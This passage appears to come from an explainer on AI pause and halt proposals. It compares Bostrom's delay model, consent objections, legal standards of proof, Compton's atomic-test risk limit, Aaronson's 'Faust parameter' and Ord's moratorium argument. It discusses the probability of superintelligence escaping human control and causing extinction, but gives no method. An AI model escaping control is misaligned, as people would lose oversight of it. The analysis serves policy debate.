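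Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life. But the actual death rate is about 0.8 per cent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The model therefore has about three times too many deaths in the first years of a delay, which are the years that matter when deciding on a short pause.

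The best length for a pause depends heavily on the assumed death rate. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting for a year lowers it by 2 points. In Bostrom's version, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year and AI would have saved about four-fifths of them, so the gain and the loss almost cancel out and the best wait is eight months. With a death rate of 1 per cent, which is closer to what people alive today will face over the next decade, the same formula gives a best wait of more than eight years.

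Other assumptions can change the result just as much. In the basic model, if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, launching immediately is best. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again. Bostrom advised readers not to pay too much attention to the exact numbers, and it's hard to see how a government could use them to choose a date.

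The pause letter also called for a delay at an earlier stage than the table covers. The table is about delaying the launch of a superintelligence that already exists, and nobody had one in March 2023. In a later version of the model, Bostrom let people speed up development as well as pause at the end. One of his examples assumes that superintelligence is five years away, that the risk is 20 per cent, and that safety work is much more productive once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is then to build the system immediately and wait 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have been launched. If the initial risk is 95 per cent, the same example gives no reason to speed up.

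### Who chooses the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom never mentioned consent. He argued that a heart patient decides whether to have the operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people. Because he thought requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, he proposed requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch.

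This is a good objection to the surgery analogy, but a halt also denies possible benefits to people who have not agreed to it. Someone with a fatal illness might want to take the risk, and under the halt call a coalition of states would refuse on their behalf. A majority vote would settle this fairly only if the minority's claim not to be killed were no stronger than its claim to a possible cure, and most people probably think it is stronger.

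Different people would also choose different dates for superintelligence. Bostrom argued that the old, the ill and the poor should usually want it sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young and healthy people can wait for it to become safer. He therefore thought giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. Jones likewise expected poor people to be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, because extra money is worth more to them.

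Both arguments hold only if the benefits reach those people. A LessWrong reader of Bostrom's paper imagined a case in which only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. That would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours, and nobody else would have a selfish reason to accept any risk. Another reader thought Bostrom had overlooked outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

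Häggström also doubted that many people want the trade in Bostrom's calculation. He guessed that the average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He had no survey to support this, but the guess is reasonable, since many people care more about their children's future, or about humanity continuing, than about living for centuries. Bostrom argued that people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström pointed out that this argument covers only people who are already alive.

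Some of the benefits might also come without superintelligence. Several LessWrong readers suggested ordinary medical research, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) or narrower kinds of AI. A halt forgoes only the benefits that people could not get another way, so progress of this kind would reduce the losses from a long halt. Bostrom agreed that effective treatments for ageing could justify waiting much longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he thought a 50-year delay might lose less than a ten-year delay would now. But he did not estimate how likely such treatments are, and the losses from an indefinite halt depend heavily on that.

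### Counting future generations

One LessWrong reader tested how much Bostrom's waiting times depend on leaving out future people. The reader assumed that people alive today would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. In every case where Bostrom's model had favoured an immediate launch, the wait was now at least four years. The method is crude, because it uses up the full 10 per cent whether or not the extra waiting makes AI much safer, but it shows that a small concern for later generations is enough to lengthen the wait from months to years.

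In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Bostrom cites, Binder (2021) starts from the interests of humanity as a whole and compares the risk of launching advanced AI with the other dangers to humanity that build up during the wait. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as that year adds to the risk from other dangers. Suppose that all other dangers together have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. If the risk from AI starts at the same 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until that risk is a little under 1 per cent.

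That result supports a long but finite halt. The halt would be shorter if other dangers were greater and advanced AI could prevent them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that sharing safety methods with people who care only about their own survival might encourage them to launch earlier, since they should rationally accept even larger risks.

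In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for AI's benefits. He lowered the discount rate until people in the distant future counted almost as much as people today. If AI brings infinite wealth but no change in mortality, the cutoff at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from about 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live twice as long.

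The 91 per cent applies only if humanity must choose between using AI now and never using it. If people can develop it safely after a delay, only those who live during the delay miss out on the longer lives. The figure therefore applies to Yudkowsky's indefinite halt only if he meant it to be permanent. His article does not say, but Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and have suggested that genetically enhanced humans could help to make it safe.

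If the halt lasted the thirty years that Yudkowsky thought the safety work might take, about 1.9 billion people would die during it at the current death rate. If AI would have saved them all, and only people alive today count as lost in an extinction, the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 23 percentage points to break even. If extinction would also prevent ten future lives for each person alive now, the required reduction is about 2 points, and with a thousand future lives per person it is about 0.02 points.

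## How safe is safe enough to resume

How long people would go without AI's benefits depends on when training may start again. The halt call has no condition for restarting. The Future of Life Institute included several in the pause letter, and all of them allow some risk. Anyone who would resume training once they are 99 per cent sure that no catastrophe will follow is accepting a 1 per cent chance that one will. If q is the confidence in safety that a standard requires, the highest probability of catastrophe it tolerates is

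1 − q.

A standard tolerates no risk only if q = 1, and nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can be completely certain about a new technology.

### "Confident"

The Future of Life Institute wrote that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. "Confident" has no agreed numerical meaning, and readers can misjudge even phrases that have an official one. The UN's climate science panel reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent, but survey respondents took it to mean 65 to 75 per cent, according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), an article on how judges quantify standards of proof.

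The institute also did not say who "we" are. The forecasters with strong records in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, so they were more than 99 per cent confident that it would not happen. Tegmark, the institute's president, put it at 50 per cent. The letter adds that the confidence must be "well justified", so a hunch is not enough, but it does not specify whose judgement counts.

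### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

The letter's most demanding phrase is about safety protocols, which should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A criminal court must be this sure of someone's guilt before it convicts. *Reasonable Doubt* (Contarino, 2021) explains that American courts have traditionally left the phrase undefined, with the Supreme Court's approval, so researchers have asked judges and jurors to express it as a probability. The best-known results are in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971), and *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports them alongside later ones.

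| Who answered | Average certainty required | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 state and federal judges, 1971 | 89 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 69 jurors in Illinois, 1971 | 79 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Federal judges, 1982 | 90.3 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
| 480 adults eligible for jury service, 1996 | 61 per cent | 39 per cent |

A newer survey of judges produced an average very close to the one from 1971. But the judges in the 1971 study differed widely. About a third wanted complete certainty, a third wanted 90 or 95 per cent, and a third were satisfied with 80. Contarino nevertheless describes judges' understanding of the phrase as uniform.

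At least one court has relied on these numbers. A robbery victim in Washington, D.C., rated her certainty about a suspect as "seven or eight" out of ten, and an appeals court overturned the guilty finding partly because judges in the 1971 study had required more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

If 90 to 95 per cent certainty is enough, the letter's standard permits a 5 to 10 per cent chance of disaster. For human extinction, that is an expected loss of 405 to 810 million lives. The institute is very unlikely to have meant this. On a literal reading, many experts could also have said in March 2023 that AI already met the standard. The median AI researcher in the 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent, and the median expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent.

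The risk also accumulates with each system developed under the protocols. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 40 per cent.

A more charitable reading is that the auditors should be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk is tiny. Suppose they are 95 per cent sure that a system's risk is below one in a million, but the risk is 20 per cent if they are wrong. The overall probability of catastrophe is then about 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that the auditors have misjudged the system. That is much lower than 5 per cent, but still ten thousand times the one-in-a-million limit they believe the system meets.

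### Reasonable risk and Compton's limit

The Future of Life Institute's footnote to the phrase cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent. These principles require that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". This wording is weaker in that it does not make developers prove anything, but it may be stricter about catastrophe, because what counts as reasonable depends on the size of the harm. A fixed requirement of 95 per cent certainty that a system is safe would allow one with a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone, yet hardly anyone would call that risk reasonable.

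One numerical limit on the risk of ending the world comes from the project that built the atomic bomb. Before the first test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the heat might set off a chain reaction in the sea or the air. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, discussed this with the writer Pearl Buck for a 1959 article. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

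Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports that Compton calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of three in a million. Buck's wording, as quoted in Inside Science, supports the higher figure, but as a limit that Compton had set.

With 8.1 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 24,000 lives. Compton's limit is more than 30,000 times as strict as a limit of 10 per cent. But the physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, objected to putting any probability on the disaster: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists had shown that a burning patch of air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained.

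The physicists could be so sure because they had a well-tested theory. Nobody has one for advanced AI, and trials alone cannot replace it. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below r, a tester needs about 3/r independent trials without a failure, or roughly 60 trials for a limit of 5 per cent and a million for Compton's limit. If a failure meant extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

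### Confidence that rises with the stakes

The letter also includes a sliding scale, on which confidence must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". The usual justification for the courtroom standard works in a similar way. Dhami et al., in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, trace the 90 per cent reading to the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is m times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above

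m / (m + 1).

With m = 10, the required confidence is about 91 per cent. For AI, the two possible mistakes are approving a system that causes catastrophe and holding back one that would have been safe. If the first mistake is 10,000 times as bad as the second, the required confidence is 99.99 per cent. Blackstone's reasoning therefore leads to a far stricter standard for AI than the percentage that judges use in court.

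The simplest version of a sliding scale is

tolerable risk = K / size of the harm,

where K is a constant, the expected loss that society is willing to accept. The institute gave no formula, so the values of K in the table are invented.

| Deaths if the system fails | Tolerable risk if K is 1 death | Tolerable risk if K is 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
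| 8.1 billion | 1 in 8.1 billion | 1 in 8.1 million |

Even with the looser constant, the tolerable risk of extinction is about 1/24 of Compton's limit. If we also count ten lost future lives for each present one, the tolerable risk falls by another factor of 11. For anyone who puts no upper limit on the loss, the tolerable risk is zero, and training could never resume.

This formula leaves out the benefits, although a system's "potential effects" include good ones. Suppose a system brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is not. Approving it has a positive expected value when the probability of disaster is below

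B / (B + L).

If a more capable system doubles both the possible benefit (B) and the possible harm (L), this limit does not change. The required confidence should rise only if L grows faster than B. That is likely as the harm approaches extinction, because extinction is permanent and a delay usually only postpones the benefits. In that case, B is only the value of having the system sooner.

### Whether the printing press would have passed

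The first of Aaronson's four questions to the signatories was whether their reasoning would have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet. People did not know what those would lead to either, and somebody was very likely to misuse them.

The printing press would have failed the letter's tests, because nobody in the 15th century could have been confident that its effects would be positive. Aaronson linked the printing press to Europe's religious wars, which killed millions. If K were one death, the tolerable chance of such a war would have been below one in a million.

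Aaronson allowed that people who share Yudkowsky's outlook have an answer: AI "could become to us as we are to orangutans". The difference is real, since printing left people alive and able to deal with its consequences, and a hostile superhuman AI might not. But "could" is again only a claim about possibility. People could also imagine the atomic bomb igniting the air, and the physicists rightly went ahead with the test once they had calculated that it would not. A rule that stops AI but allows printing must therefore require both that the possible disaster be irreversible and that its probability be above some cutoff. Signatories who worried only about misinformation or lost jobs cannot use the orangutan answer.

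One of Aaronson's readers thought a better comparison was breeding people whose abilities far exceed everyone else's, which almost everyone rejects. Another, the one who had preferred an eighteen-month pause, accepted that the reasoning should apply to every technology, but only to dangers people can already foresee. This reader thought training could resume once regulators had prepared for those dangers, and that it would be "utterly incoherent" to wait until nobody could be surprised. This standard is achievable and might have delayed printing only briefly, but it gives no protection against dangers nobody has foreseen.

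Aaronson would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop. He wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. A month earlier, in *Should GPT exist?*, he had suggested that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001 per cent of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Waiting for harm before pausing works if small accidents come before large ones, but it would fail if the first serious accident killed everyone.

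### What would end the pause

Aaronson's third question was how anyone would know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than going ahead. If no one could tell, he asked, why would the precautionary principle not apply forever?

*Should GPT exist?* argued that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s worked on the principle that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. In its account, they drove up the cost of nuclear power, so the world burned more fossil fuel, which helped to cause climate change. A reader replied that most of them must have expected fossil fuels to run out soon anyway. Even if that excuses the campaigners, developers could never resume training under a standard that becomes stricter whenever they meet it.

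According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky's side says it will be safe to continue when, and only when, people understand AI systems so deeply that they "can mathematically explain why they won't do anything bad". This gives a pause an end point, and the 1946 calculation about the atmosphere shows that scientists can sometimes reach a similar one. But the physicists had to rule out a single, precisely defined reaction. "Anything bad" is much harder to define, and a proof about an AI system is only as reliable as its assumptions about the system and the world.

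This standard tolerates some risk too. Suppose one such proof in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and a system approved because of that mistake would have a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then 0.9 per cent.

The words "only when" also leave the other half of Aaronson's question unanswered. If a war or a pandemic became more likely to end humanity than AI was, and AI could help prevent it, waiting for proof of safety could be more dangerous than resuming. Binder's rule deals with this case by ending the wait once other dangers build up faster than safety work reduces the risk from AI, but it would often approve a system before anyone had proved it safe.

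### Personal cutoffs

According to Struckman and Kupiec, James Koppel did not think any system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. He is the signatory who would give up powerful AI over even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and the word "even" suggests that his cutoff may be lower.

In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, Aaronson defined his "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent. That figure counts only the benefit of knowledge, so someone who also expected AI to cure diseases might accept a higher risk. The economic models of AI's benefits gave cutoffs from about 2 to 57 per cent.

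Some readers took the 2 per cent for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said so, but then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent. Later, in *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that his "rigorous Bayesian methodology" had been to take the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends might consider sane, about 50 per cent, and what his other friends might, about 0.1 per cent.

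Aaronson's estimate and cutoff were both about 2 per cent, which alone would seem to leave him almost undecided about whether to go ahead. He also thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in causing its extinction. If so, AI would not increase the total risk of extinction, and he could favour continuing "with extreme caution" even if his cutoff were zero.

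| Standard | Highest tolerable probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt, average juror in 1971 | 21 per cent | 1.7 billion |
| Reasonable doubt, average federal judge in 1982 | 9.7 per cent | 790 million |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | Up to 2 per cent | 160 million |
| Koppel's cutoff | Below 1 per cent | Under 81 million |
| Compton's limit | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
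| Sliding scale with K at one death | 1 in 8.1 billion | 1 |

Koppel and Aaronson have similar risk thresholds in this table, although only one of them signed the letter. Both are far stricter than the courtroom standard, but they would accept a risk thousands of times higher than Compton would.

### Scientific consensus and a calculated risk

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The institute lists more than 134,000 signatures.

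The statement is clearer than the pause letter about whose confidence counts. It still gives no number for acceptable risk, so each scientist would have to decide what "safely" means. If a broad consensus means nine scientists in ten, the risk would have to be low enough to satisfy all but the most cautious tenth, so the standard for lifting the ban would probably be stricter than the typical scientist's own.

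Public buy-in addresses the pause letter's complaint about unelected technology leaders. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the institute's own polling, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. But the public might refuse a safe system because of lost jobs, or welcome a risky one that promised cures. Requiring scientists to agree as well guards against only the second mistake. The wording "not lifted before" makes the two conditions a minimum, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met.

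In May 2025, Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quoted him as saying that it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it". He expected that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

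That is 300,000 times Compton's limit. But under the proposal, as The Guardian describes it, companies would make an estimate with no limit to compare it with. A company could report a Compton constant of 1 per cent and go ahead, which Koppel would oppose and Aaronson might accept. Companies also have a reason to report low figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has a sound basis for such estimates applies to Tegmark's 90 per cent as much as to a company's 1 per cent. The calculation could still be useful if companies had to publish their assumptions, because outsiders could then see which ones produced the result.

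### Pause or moratorium

People could disagree about whether a system has met any of these standards, and the default would then determine whether development resumes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, therefore prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause implies that development resumes automatically, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it, according to the summary of his July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026). Ord thinks humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy it would need to create superintelligence.

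The default can matter more than the level of proof required. Suppose that a review of a stop has a 10 per cent chance of finding clear evidence that the next system is safe, a 10 per cent chance of finding clear evidence that it is dangerous, and an 80 per cent chance of being inconclusive. Training would resume in 90 per cent of cases if the rule is to resume unless someone has shown a danger, but in only 10 per cent if the rule is to stay stopped until someone has shown that the system is safe.

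The pause letter can be read as a call for either a pause or a moratorium, as Ord distinguishes them. A six-month pause suggests that training will resume, but developing powerful systems "only once we are confident" means that training stays stopped while doubts remain. The institute also used "moratorium", without Ord's distinction, for the government measure it wanted if the laboratories did not agree to pause. The halt call is for a moratorium in his sense.

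Ord's default has its own risks. The interview summary mentions a public backlash, a build-up of computing power, and many developers waiting just below the permitted level, ready to race when the ban ends. It also suggests that a long moratorium might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on superintelligence. Governments could limit the build-up of computing power by extending the restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment.
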